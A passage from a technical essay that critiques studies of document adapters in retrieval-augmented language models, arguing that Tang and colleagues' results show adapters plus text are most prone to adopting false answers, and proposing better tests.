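Few existing experiments could settle the matter. Of the studies described here, only Tang and colleagues' used deliberately false documents. They turned 900 of ConFiQA's altered passages into adapters and counted agreement with the false answers as success. The unmodified model gave these answers least often, followed by the model with adapters alone, with text alone, and with both. Tang and colleagues call this improved faithfulness and conclude that the adapters don't amplify hallucinations. But the answers were false, so combining adapters with text, which did best in their other tests, was also the most prone to harmful overrides in this one.

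That is what one would expect from counting a document twice, which context-aware decoding can also do. The adapter and the text both push the answer in the same direction, even though they come from the same page and share all its errors.

Tang and colleagues also replaced retrieved passages with random ones. Even when all three passages were irrelevant, the model with adapters did at least as well as the model without documents. They take this as a sign that the model can disregard unhelpful adapters. A simpler explanation is that these small adapters hold little content, so the wrong ones do little harm. The experiment also doesn't test how the model handles false answers, since irrelevant passages don't offer any answer to the question.

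A proper test would need the same matched true and false documents as a test of gates. It should supply each document both as an adapter and as text, to show whether moving the document into the weights changes the balance between harmful overrides and failed updates.

How much a mistake matters depends on how long the weights are kept. If DuckDuckGo had stored the rabies hoax in its own adapter, it could have deleted that one file. A memory like ResMem's holds what it learned from all of English Wikipedia in a single network, with no separate part for each article. Developers who found that an article was false would have to retrain the network or block the wrong answer some other way.
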